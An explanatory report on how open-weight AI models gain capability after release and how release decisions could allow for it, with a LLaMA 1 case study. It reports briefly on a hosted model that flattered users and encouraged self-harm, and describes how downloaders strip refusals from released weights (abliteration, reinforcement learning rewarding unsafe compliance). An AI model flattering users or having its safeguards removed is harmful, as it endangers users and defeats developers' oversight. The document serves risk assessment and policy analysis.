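# How open-weight AI models gain capability after release, and whether a release decision can allow for it

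## Why a weight release cannot be undone, and what the decision has to predict

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the model produces in response to any input. After training, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer the model as a service, or publish them as a file.

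The file is small compared with the work needed to produce it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models the company released that August has 116.8 billion parameters. They take up 60.8 GiB, and the model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Training it took 2.1 million hours of processor time, or about 240 years on one processor. Anyone who downloads the file can build on the model without repeating that training.

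Developers of open-weight models usually publish the weights but keep the training data and training code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Most of these models are therefore not open source, although people often call them that. Without the data and code, anyone who downloads a model has to improve it from its released state. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) lists changes that weights alone may not permit, such as rebuilding the model on a different mixture of data or trying another architecture.

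### One decision against many

Somebody who uses a hosted model sends it text through a website or a programming interface (an API) and gets text back. The provider can filter requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts and change the model at any time. Some providers also let customers train a hosted model further, but the customer never gets a copy of the trained model. Somebody who downloads a model runs it on their own machine, and can switch off the filters, alter the weights and give the altered copy to anyone. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes Microsoft and NVIDIA as saying that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable".

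In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and OpenAI had no equivalent way to withdraw it.

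Developers also can't monitor downloaded copies of a model or ban people who misuse them, because they don't oversee the systems on which those copies run. By contrast, Anthropic could ban accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that might support biological weapons development because it oversees the system on which Claude runs, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

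Irreversible does not mean that nothing helps. Hosting sites can delete a model, which stops many casual users. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that halting downloads slows the spread, and that a developer can hurry a bad model into disuse by publishing a safer replacement. But private copies remain, a motivated person will find one, and no one can make the owners install an update. (Nor is the hosted developer's control perfect. Thieves can steal weights, and users break through the safeguards of hosted models too. The difference lies in what the developer can do the morning after.)

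The developer of a hosted model can revise its early decisions. If a new training trick appears two years on, the developer can test the model again, then restrict or withdraw it. Publishing the weights is a single decision for all later years, including years in which people know techniques that nobody knew on release day. A developer that waits can still publish next year, but no developer can withdraw weights once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" for this reason. A staged release, which widens access step by step, only postpones the final step.

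### How others improve published weights

A base model is a model that has finished pretraining, the long first phase of learning from trillions of words or word fragments, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Any later training is post-training, whether the developer or someone else does it. A derivative is a model made by modifying released weights.

The most common way to modify a released model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a comparatively small dataset, such as medical notes or text in a minority language. Many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed.

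Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described it in July 2026 as much more compute-efficient than training from scratch. Its effect is hard to forecast because teachers keep improving, and a model published today may be trained next year on the outputs of a teacher that does not exist yet.

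Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without a teacher. The model attempts tasks, a program checks its answers, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. RLVR works only where someone can write a program to check the answers, as with mathematics problems or code that has tests.

Continued pretraining resumes large-scale training on billions of words of new text. It costs far more than fine-tuning, but it can add a whole language or subject that the model lacked.

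Merging combines the weights of several derivatives of one base model, in the simplest case by averaging them. It takes little computing power and no new training data, so a hobbyist can combine the work of several teams.

Other improvements don't change the weights. A user can connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a terminal. This is one form of elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model can give, by prompting, tools, repeated sampling or training. Repeated sampling is measured by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Pass@k can be much higher than the score for a single try, which matters to anyone who can easily check which answers are correct.

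A model's score can change substantially while its weights stay the same. By OpenAI's figures, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.3% on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, at its low reasoning setting and 95.8% at its high one. A short phrase in the instructions switches between the settings. Tools raised the low-setting score to 75.4% but added less than a point at the high setting. OpenAI trained these settings into the model and knew about them on release day, so these gains don't count as later improvement. But an evaluator who had tested only the low setting would have underestimated the model's best score by almost forty points.

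### The quantity to predict

What the decision needs is the best performance that anyone can obtain from these weights by a chosen date. A little notation helps. Let *W* be the weights, *T* the date, and *M*(*T*, *B*) the set of all methods available by then to someone with budget *B*, counting the datasets, teachers and tools that exist at that time. Let *s* be the score on a test of some dangerous skill. Then the quantity is

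*C*(*W*, *T*, *B*) = the maximum of *s*(*m*(*W*)) over all methods *m* in *M*(*T*, *B*).

A release decision has to predict the highest capability anyone could get from the weights, rather than the average, because once one competent team uploads its derivative, people with no training skill can run it. For a fixed budget, this maximum almost never falls over time, since methods accumulate and computing gets cheaper.

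The budget is necessary because someone with unlimited money could overwrite all the weights and train a leading model in their place. "What anyone can obtain from *W*" would then just mean "the best model anyone can build".

Post-release growth is the rise in *C* between publication and the date *T*. The release margin is the gap a developer leaves between a model's measured worst-case capability and the level the developer judges dangerous, to allow for that growth. If the dangerous level is *L*, the rule is to publish only when measured worst case + margin < *L*.

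Evaluators testing a model on release day may miss some of what its weights can already do, and they cannot try methods that nobody has invented yet. Better testing reduces the first problem but not the second.

Official advice has mostly dealt with the first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessment under malicious fine-tuning, and OpenAI ran such an assessment on gpt-oss-120b with its own training stack before releasing the model. It concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry or in cyber offence. This is good evidence of what a very capable attacker could have done with the model in August 2025, but weaker evidence of what one could do in 2027. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites a blunter warning from David Krueger,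 a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### Removing refusals, eliciting ability, adding ability

Reports that somebody has "unlocked" an open model tend to run together things that call for quite different forecasts.

Removing a model's refusals changes whether it answers dangerous requests. Developers train models to decline these requests, but a downloader can train that behaviour away or edit it out of the weights, a procedure called abliteration. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed the refusals of gpt-oss with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts. The model gained no new skill, but its refusals of such prompts fell to nearly 0%, and it could keep its scores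 on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

Eliciting ability means getting a model to use more of what its weights already contain. A model may have learned the relevant chemistry in pretraining and still answer badly because it reasons too briefly or cannot look up a figure. More reasoning, a search tool or ten attempts instead of one will fix that. So will fine-tuning on examples that mainly show the model what form a good answer takes.

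Adding ability means giving a model something its weights did not hold, such as the contents of papers that were not in the training data, or a skill that no amount of sampling would have revealed. Seger and colleagues warned in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that people with the weights can fine-tune a model to strengthen its dangerous capabilities and to introduce new ones.

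In practice, eliciting a capability is hard to distinguish from adding one. After removing gpt-oss's refusals, Wallace and colleagues trained it to browse the web for biology and to use a terminal for capture-the-flag exercises, which are staged hacking problems. Such training probably does some of both, and the final score alone doesn't show how much of each.

The forecast still differs for each kind of gain. It is sensible to assume that users will remove a model's refusals on the day of release. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which refers to models with their refusals removed. A developer needs no safety margin for this, because it can remove the refusals itself and test the resulting model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports doing this for every release candidate in its misuse evaluations. Ability already in the weights has a limit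 that nobody knows exactly, but developers can get closer to it with more effort before release. Ability that others add later depends on the data, teacher models and money they will have, which a developer can only forecast.

Filtering a dangerous subject out of the pretraining data before release changes which forecast applies, because there is much less knowledge to elicit and an attacker has to add it. The UK AI Security Institute, working with EleutherAI and Oxford, found that such filtering could resist adversarial fine-tuning more than ten times as effectively as defences added after training. However, Casper and colleagues note that filtering was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. They also expect enough fine-tuning on enough data to undo any model's safeguards, so filtering only makes an attack slower and more expensive.

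### What a margin protects, and what it gives up

Most post-release growth is harmless or welcome. Better legal drafting threatens nobody. Growth becomes a safety question in a few domains where a single success could do very great damage, above all biology and cyber offence. Zhang reports that nearly all the safety policies published by leading developers set capability triggers for offensive cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (Grave harm from modified open models already exists elsewhere. Casper and colleagues describe altered image models as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.)

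The case for caution looks stronger in biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponize a pandemic-level virus quickly with widely available materials, while defending against one takes years even when things go well. In cyber offence the balance is more contested, because an attacker needs only one way in but defenders can use the same models. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified Hugging Face's own investigation as an attack and blocked it, so its staff turned to open-weight models. One incident doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more, but it does show that withholding weights can weaken security as well as reduce convenience.

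The other benefits of open weights are easier to count. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a published model is the only kind that most universities and countries can take apart. DeepSeek's release of R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model near the frontier. Hospitals and law firms can run open models on their own premises and keep sensitive data there. Revolut, a bank, says it cut coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models (Cybernews, *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*). The July 2026 industry letter defending open weights, which had 235 company signatories by Willison's count (2026, *Open letters about AI development*), also argues that they improve resilience, because closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Even Amodei, who did not sign the letter, calls open models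 without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Permanence is also a benefit, though it alarms biosecurity analysts. An organization that builds on a downloaded model, such as a small ministry of health, can keep the model and go on improving it whatever the developer does next.

A release margin holds back models that are harmless today because of what they might become. This immediately gives up some of the benefits of release to avoid a harm that is only forecast. Some users also lose more than others. If attackers have good substitutes for a withheld model and defenders do not, withholding it mostly delays the defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) therefore asks release committees for evidence on which substitutes each kind of actor already has and which users a release would newly enable.

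So the margin should be no wider than the evidence requires, and finding that width takes several steps. The first is to measure growth on a scale that allows comparison between models, such as the capability boundary, which is a high quantile of the scores that post-trained models reach, as a function of their base model's pretraining compute. The second is to examine the records of past releases to see how much their weights gained and by which methods. The third is to look at the costs, which determine who could repeat those gains. The fourth is to convert the gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an enhancement. The developer then compares the forecast with what newer models will offer anyway before deciding whether to publish.

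## Measuring how far a released model has improved

No evaluator can observe the best score that anyone could get from a set of weights by a given date. They can observe a record, in the sense in which athletics keeps records. Fix the weights and the test, then write down at each date the highest score that any derivative has reached so far. If *D*(*t*) is the set of derivatives of *W* that somebody has published and tested by date *t*, then

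*R*(*t*) = the maximum of *s*(*d*) over all derivatives *d* in *D*(*t*), and measured growth = *R*(*t*) − *R*(0).

The starting value *R*(0) should come from the best version available on release day, tested with its refusals removed and with sensible prompts. An evaluator who starts from the raw base model will count the developer's instruction training as community progress. The record can never fall, and it is only a lower bound on what people could have achieved, because it leaves out anything that nobody tried, published or tested.

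A new model from the same developer counts as an improvement to the released model only if it was built from the same weights. Meta trained Llama 3 from scratch, so someone who has only the Llama 2 weights gains nothing from Llama 3's better scores. If they retrain Llama 2 using Llama 3 as a teacher, the retrained Llama 2 does count. Meta could also have kept Llama 3 private, so Llama 3's abilities are a consequence of the later decision to release it.

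Model names don't reliably show whether one model descends from another. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are separate base models, although they are two sizes in the same Alibaba product line. Alibaba's coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, however, does descend from Qwen2.5-7B, so it counts when measuring how far that model has improved.

### Finding the derivatives

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) joins the entries for 1.86 million models into family trees, some nearly 40 generations deep. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot with 3.02 million recorded links between parent and child models.

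Many of these links involve no new ability. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, eighteen models had been derived directly from IBM's Granite 3.1 base model. Five were fine-tunes, and the other thirteen were quantizations, which are copies that store the weights at lower precision to fit on smaller machines.

Counts of derivatives also vary by source. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 that same month, according to Fortune (2026). The total hardly matters for measuring improvement, which depends on the strongest derivative, but a missing link can matter a great deal if that derivative's uploader didn't record which model it came from. Because Hugging Face's metadata often lacks such details, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) hired annotators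 for *Economies of Open Intelligence* to document 2,875 heavily downloaded models, including what each derived from. Doing the same by hand for two million models isn't feasible.

### The one-month plateau

Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025), in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, came closest to plotting the record curve. They used the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face that scored every submitted model on the same six tests: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (everyday inference), MMLU (exam knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). For base models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI, they picked out the fine-tunes that raised the average score and plotted them against days since the base model's release.

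Llama 3 8B improved by more than 10% within a few days. Mistral 7B and the first Llama improved by about 15%, over a longer period. Microsoft's Phi-3 barely improved, perhaps because Microsoft had already optimised it or because fewer people worked on it.

Vake and colleagues divided the gains by the logarithm of the number of derivatives, because popular models get more attempts at improvement and early gains come more easily than later ones. On the adjusted curve, the community "seems to exhaust most beneficial approaches in about one month", though improvements continued more slowly after that.

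If this held in general, a developer could reproduce the first month of experimenting before release and leave only a thin margin for later gains. But a record score also stops rising when people stop trying to beat it. Vake and colleagues observe that when a well-known developer releases a model, much of the experimenting shifts to it. Their curves therefore can't show whether an older model could not improve further or people had stopped working on it.

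The tests may also have stopped being able to measure improvement. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) later divided the results from the same version of the leaderboard into four periods and found all six tests saturated by the third. They concluded that the tests were already either too old or badly contaminated while the leaderboard was still running.

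Vake and colleagues also relied on uploaders to report their models' ancestry, and many did not. They left out merges because they couldn't assign credit for them, although merged models had entered the leaderboard with high scores.

An average over six tests can also hide a large jump in one skill, and release decisions turn on single skills. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 derivatives of four base models and compared the best of them with the best widely used version. For Mistral 7B, the best overall score was 14 points higher. On GSM8K alone, the best derivative scored 80.7% against 40.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B the overall gain was only 3.4 points, but a mathematics version made by NVIDIA raised GSM8K from 83.2% to 96.0%. Each test had about 500 questions, so picking the top scorer among several hundred models will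 exaggerate small gains by a few points through luck. Luck doesn't produce forty points. (Training on GSM8K-like questions might, which is a different worry.)

### Capability boundaries

Zhang and colleagues asked more broadly how high a base model's post-trained versions score, given the amount of computing used in pretraining. They combined about 5,000 models from existing leaderboards with more than 2,000 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, that they tested themselves. They used six harder tests from the leaderboard's second version.

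Their answer for each test is a capability boundary, the curve below which 98% of post-trained models fall at each level of pretraining compute. With *z* as the base-10 logarithm of that compute, counted in arithmetic operations, the curve is

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* · σ(*a* + *βz*), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. It starts from a floor *y*₀ and levels off at *y*₀ + *L*, which cannot exceed 1. The parameter *a* shifts it sideways, and *β* sets how steeply it climbs. Zhang and colleagues require *β* to be at least zero, so more compute never lowers the boundary. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as a model the same distance below it, so the curve follows the top of the points instead of their middle.

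There are good reasons to prefer a high quantile of derivatives' scores to the maximum. The maximum rises with the number of attempts even when methods stay the same, and one freak result can determine it. For example, a derivative of Llama 3.2 1B that its uploader called "Benchmaxx" scored 0.48 on the hardest level of the MATH test, while the next-best derivative of that model scored 0.08.

A quantile such as the 98th percentile is useful to an engineer who wants to know what a competent team can count on reaching. A release committee has to worry about the models above that boundary, and a set of 5,000 will by definition contain about a hundred of them. The committee's worst case is therefore at least as capable as a model at the boundary.

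The table lists the boundary for a base model that used 10²⁴ operations in pretraining, and what happened to the boundary over time.

| Test | What it asks for | Boundary at 10²⁴ operations | Movement between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 0.83 | Some early rise |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 0.70 | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in the set | 0.54 | Rising |
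| GPQA | Hard science questions | 0.42 | Stable |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 0.54 | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 0.56 | Stable |

Suppose a developer's model at this level of compute scores 0.35 on MATH Level 5 after the developer's own post-training. Other teams have reached 0.54 on similar budgets using existing recipes. The developer should assume that somebody will close this 0.19 gap soon after release, and should add any allowance for methods not yet invented on top of that.

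Zhang and colleagues also compared raw base models with the boundary. The base models were already close to it on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Post-training therefore seems to add much more to reasoning and instruction-following than to knowledge, which matters when a danger depends mainly on one or the other.

To test stability, they fitted the boundary on one period and checked it against the next, using four periods that ended in March 2025. On four of the six tests, the share of new models under the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This figure counts models and doesn't measure how much scores rose. Because the share can't exceed 100%, it could only leave that range by falling below 96%, and at 96% twice as many models as expected would have beaten the old boundary. A second measure, which also accounts for how far models overshoot,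 was stable on the same four tests. The finding is therefore probably sound for that period, but these checks cover less than a year of change.

### Old families and new families

A rising boundary doesn't prove that fixed weights improved. Zhang and colleagues hold compute constant but not the base model, and new base models keep entering the pool. Many Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models entered between the first and second periods, when the mathematics boundary moved most. The paper also estimates that the attainable MATH score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.94 over the span of the data. No single model made that gain, and later models of that size could have had much more pretraining, on better data.

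Their fourth figure is more relevant to the question. Its two panels compare the mathematics boundary from early 2025 with models released after the leaderboard closed that March.

The panel for old families contains new derivatives of base models that the leaderboard already covered. If these models exceed the earlier boundary, the gain came from something people did to existing weights, so it counts as post-release growth. The panel for new families contains models built on later bases, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. A higher score in this panel could come from better pretraining, better post-training or both, so it shows progress in the field and can't be credited to any earlier release.

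Zhang and colleagues summarize the figure for both groups together, writing that the boundary rose mainly at the high-compute end, with "little evidence of systematic uplift at smaller compute". This suggests that another year of work did not move the upper limit much for small old models. The evidence for large old models is limited, because only 97 of the 1,346 newly tested models in their breakdown descend from the two named base models with more than 13 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B. Most of the sample also consists of the models with the most likes on Hugging Face, while Kahana and colleagues found that the best derivatives often have very few downloads.

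On the other five tests, the old boundary still lay above nearly everything released up to March 2026.

The two studies are compatible if the plateau applies only to the recipes in use at the time. Vake and colleagues collected their data in 2024, when improving a model mostly meant instruction data, chat data and merging. Thousands of people tried these on each popular model, and it's plausible that a month was enough to find most of the improvement they could produce. That finding doesn't cover recipes that nobody had yet, such as training on a stronger model's worked solutions, which spread in 2025. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new class of recipe could raise the boundary at the same compute, and that their method would detect this only after too many models had appeared above the old boundary. So capability may rise quickly after each new recipe and then stay flat until the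 next. An evaluator who measures only a flat period will set the margin too low.

### What can go wrong with the scores

A test is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model's score then rises without a matching gain in ability. Developers and hobbyists can also train on material in the style of a test, which breaks no rule but makes the score a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Contamination exaggerates growth if only the derivatives were trained on the questions. If the original model was also trained on them, its starting score is too high, which hides real growth. Once every model has been trained on the questions, scores approach the maximum and stop rising, even if the models are still improving.

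Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing models' scores on two mathematics tests. Models could have trained on AIME 2025, a competition exam, only after it was held in February 2025, whereas the other test, MATH-500, was older than every model in the comparison. The researchers predicted each model's AIME score from its MATH-500 score and checked whether models released after the exam did better than predicted. Across 90 models, the later models did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). This rules out large inflation of scores in that group of leading models, but not in the thousands of small derivatives on a public leaderboard, which developers enter to get a high rank.

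Private derivatives are a harder problem, because better test design won't reveal them. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own products has no reason to upload the result, and a group training one for cyberattacks would want to keep it secret. Public records therefore miss the malicious users that a release margin is mainly meant to guard against.

None of the tests in these three studies measures a dangerous ability, though GPQA comes closest. OpenAI did measure biology and hacking skills in its malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, but only at release. General scores may serve as a partial substitute. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors account for about 95% of the variation across their six tests, and that only one clearly rises with compute. We don't yet know whether skill at designing an exploit follows that factor, and finding out would require repeated tests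 of that skill.

### A study that would settle more

A better study would begin on release day. The team would save exact copies of perhaps a dozen base models of different sizes, including some unpopular ones, and record the best score it could get from each with refusals removed, tools connected and plenty of tokens for reasoning. Without that baseline, nobody could tell whether a higher score later came from real improvement or from poor testing at the start.

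Every three months the team would collect new derivatives, taking the popular ones and a random sample of the rest. It would check each derivative's ancestry using the model itself as well as its label. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) and *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) develop methods for checking ancestry from the model itself, although the first drew its candidates from models with fewer than 3 billion parameters.

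Testing every model in full would be impractical, but Kahana and colleagues have a search method that needs far fewer questions. They give every model the same 30 questions, keep the best 100 models, and test the remaining models on more questions in each later round. With an average of 50 questions per model, this typically found one of the top three. Documentation would have been little help, since 19 of the 24 best models they identified had no performance figures. The long-run study would need to retest the top models on fresh questions, because their earlier scores could partly reflect luck. It would also need to drop the limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) that Kahana and colleagues set for mathematics and coding answers, which could cut off a reasoning model halfway through a solution.

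The team would also have to train models itself. Each quarter it would apply the newest published recipes to the old base models, at several fixed budgets. This is the expensive part, but it would show whether a model stopped improving because it had little left to gain or because people stopped working on it. If a new recipe improves an abandoned model, the earlier plateau reflected a lack of interest. The results would also give a rough idea of what private groups could be doing with the same weights.

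The team would keep the questions unpublished and replace some each year, retaining enough old ones to make scores comparable across years. Tests of biology and hacking skills would run on closed machines, and only a few people would see the detailed results. For each base model and budget, the team would publish the highest score, the 98th-percentile score and the recipe behind each new record.

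Such a study would need to run for several years. Two years of data, roughly what Zhang and colleagues had for the models they tested themselves, may include only one new class of recipe, which is too few to estimate how often new classes appear or how much each one raises capability.

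## The first large case: LLaMA 1 in the year after its weights leaked

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four base models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a licence that barred commercial use. On 3 March somebody on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to a copy of the weights, and people began sharing the files over BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. Three days later Hugging Face deleted the copies on its site at Meta's request. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub, a site that hosts code, a notice against a download script. GitHub removed the script the next day, but the BitTorrent copies kept circulating.

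Meta had done almost no post-training on LLaMA, so outsiders started from nearly raw pretrained weights. The order and size of the gains are still informative, although newer models have long since passed every score that LLaMA or its derivatives reached in 2023.

### On a phone within two weeks

The first big change made LLaMA easier to run but didn't change its abilities. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a software developer, released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor instead of a specialised graphics chip. Quantization, here storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, shrank the smallest LLaMA, which has 6.7 billion weights, from about 13.4 GB to about 3.4 GB.

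That is small enough to run on very modest machines. In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison logged users' attempts over the following days. On 11 March a user ran the 4-bit model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer, with 4 GB of memory, at ten seconds per token. By 13 March another user had it running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later it ran on an older Pixel 5 at one token per second.

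Rounding the weights usually reduces accuracy slightly, so a laboratory with plenty of hardware gained nothing from llama.cpp. It helped people with almost no budget, who could not have run the model at all a week earlier.

### How Alpaca learned to follow instructions

A base model continues text, which is different from answering a request. In one 2023 example, a user asked LLaMA-13B for three ways central-bank bond purchases affect daily life, and it listed an increase in the money supply three times.

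On 13 March a Stanford group released the recipe for Alpaca, a derivative of LLaMA 7B that followed instructions much better. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe a procedure that many later projects copied:

1. They took 175 instructions with answers, all written by people, from an earlier project called Self-Instruct.
2. They used these as examples in prompts to text-davinci-003, a hosted OpenAI model, and had it write new instructions in the same manner.
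3. The same model answered the new instructions, which gave 52,000 pairs of instruction and answer.
4. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the pairs, which took three hours on eight graphics processors. The whole project cost less than $600.

The fourth step uses the same kind of objective as pretraining. For an instruction *x* and a teacher's answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the weights to reduce

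loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student model gives to the teacher's next token. Nothing in this formula separates facts from phrasing. The token that opens a numbered list counts as much as the token that names a capital city. And the list habit turns up in thousands of examples, while any particular fact may turn up once.

Five of the Stanford authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. That is a striking result for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the test used everyday requests such as writing emails, and the judges had built Alpaca themselves. Alpaca also made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which was the capital only until 1974.

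The team disabled its public demo soon afterwards, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. It had held back the fine-tuned weights while it asked Meta for guidance. But the recipe and data were already public, so anyone with a copy of LLaMA could repeat the work.

### Gains over the original weights

Vicuna followed on 30 March. A group led from Berkeley made it by fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT. These conversations came from real users and ran over several turns, whereas Alpaca's data consisted of single requests.

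Few projects that year tested their derivatives against the unmodified LLaMA, and most compared them with ChatGPT instead. The Vicuna team was an exception. In June, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, ran LLaMA, Alpaca and several versions of Vicuna through the same tests. These included MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on which GPT-4 grades each answer out of ten.

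| Model, as tested in June 2023 | Fine-tuning data (tokens) | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, unmodified | none | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.4 million | 4.54 | 40.1 |
| Vicuna 7B, about 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| Vicuna 7B, all conversations | 370 million | 6.00 | 47.1 |
| LLaMA 13B, unmodified | none | 2.61 | 47.0 |
| Alpaca 13B | 4.4 million | 4.53 | 48.1 |
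| Vicuna 13B, all conversations | 370 million | 6.39 | 52.1 |

LLaMA 1's MT-Bench score more than doubled after fine-tuning on about 3,000 conversations. Fine-tuning on another 365 million tokens added only 0.05. The original weights evidently contained conversational skill that very little data could elicit.

On MMLU, by contrast, the small set of conversations raised the 7B model's score by two points and the full set raised it by twelve, which brought it level with the unmodified 13B model. The model may have gained new knowledge, but MMLU questions are multiple choice with four options, so a model can also score higher by getting better at turning what it already knows into the right letter.

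Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a judge, agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where neither called a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. With the standard prompt, however, it accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. MT-Bench is therefore decent evidence of what people like, but weaker evidence of correctness.

Later projects worked on the quality of the training data. *WizardLM* (2023), from April, started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds, adding constraints, extra reasoning steps or new topics. This produced 250,000 instructions, and the team trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of them to match the amount of data behind Vicuna. Human judges preferred the result to Vicuna 7B, by 12.4 percentage points on the team's own test and by 3.8 on Vicuna's. Against ChatGPT it lost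 overall, winning 28.0% of comparisons to ChatGPT's 40.8%, but it came out ahead on the hardest questions. (The whole test had 218 questions, so the hardest ones were few.)

In May, *QLoRA* (2023) introduced Guanaco, a family of LLaMA derivatives, along with a cheaper way to fine-tune. The paper reported 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance for Guanaco on the Vicuna benchmark, which had only 80 questions and measured how good the answers looked to a judge. Neither this figure nor WizardLM's win rates measure improvement over unmodified LLaMA. Other groups adapted LLaMA derivatives to take images, as LLaVA did, or longer inputs.

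### The false promise of imitation

By May 2023 many in the industry believed that open models would soon match closed ones for very little money. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) argued that evaluators had been fooled by the models' style.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (2023) reports on three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA 7B and 13B, fine-tuned on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs. The main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with ChatGPT answers from a research collection and public chat channels. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

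On tests with checkable answers, however, broad imitation did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. The tests were MMLU, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and Natural Questions (factual questions of the kind Wikipedia answers). Scores improved with a larger base model but not with more imitation data.

Training on more imitation data did make the models' style more like ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on the most imitation data and 83% for ChatGPT itself when it answered a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The imitation models also learned to decline questionable requests, as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability and light fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to draw on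 it, so open developers should focus on building better base models.

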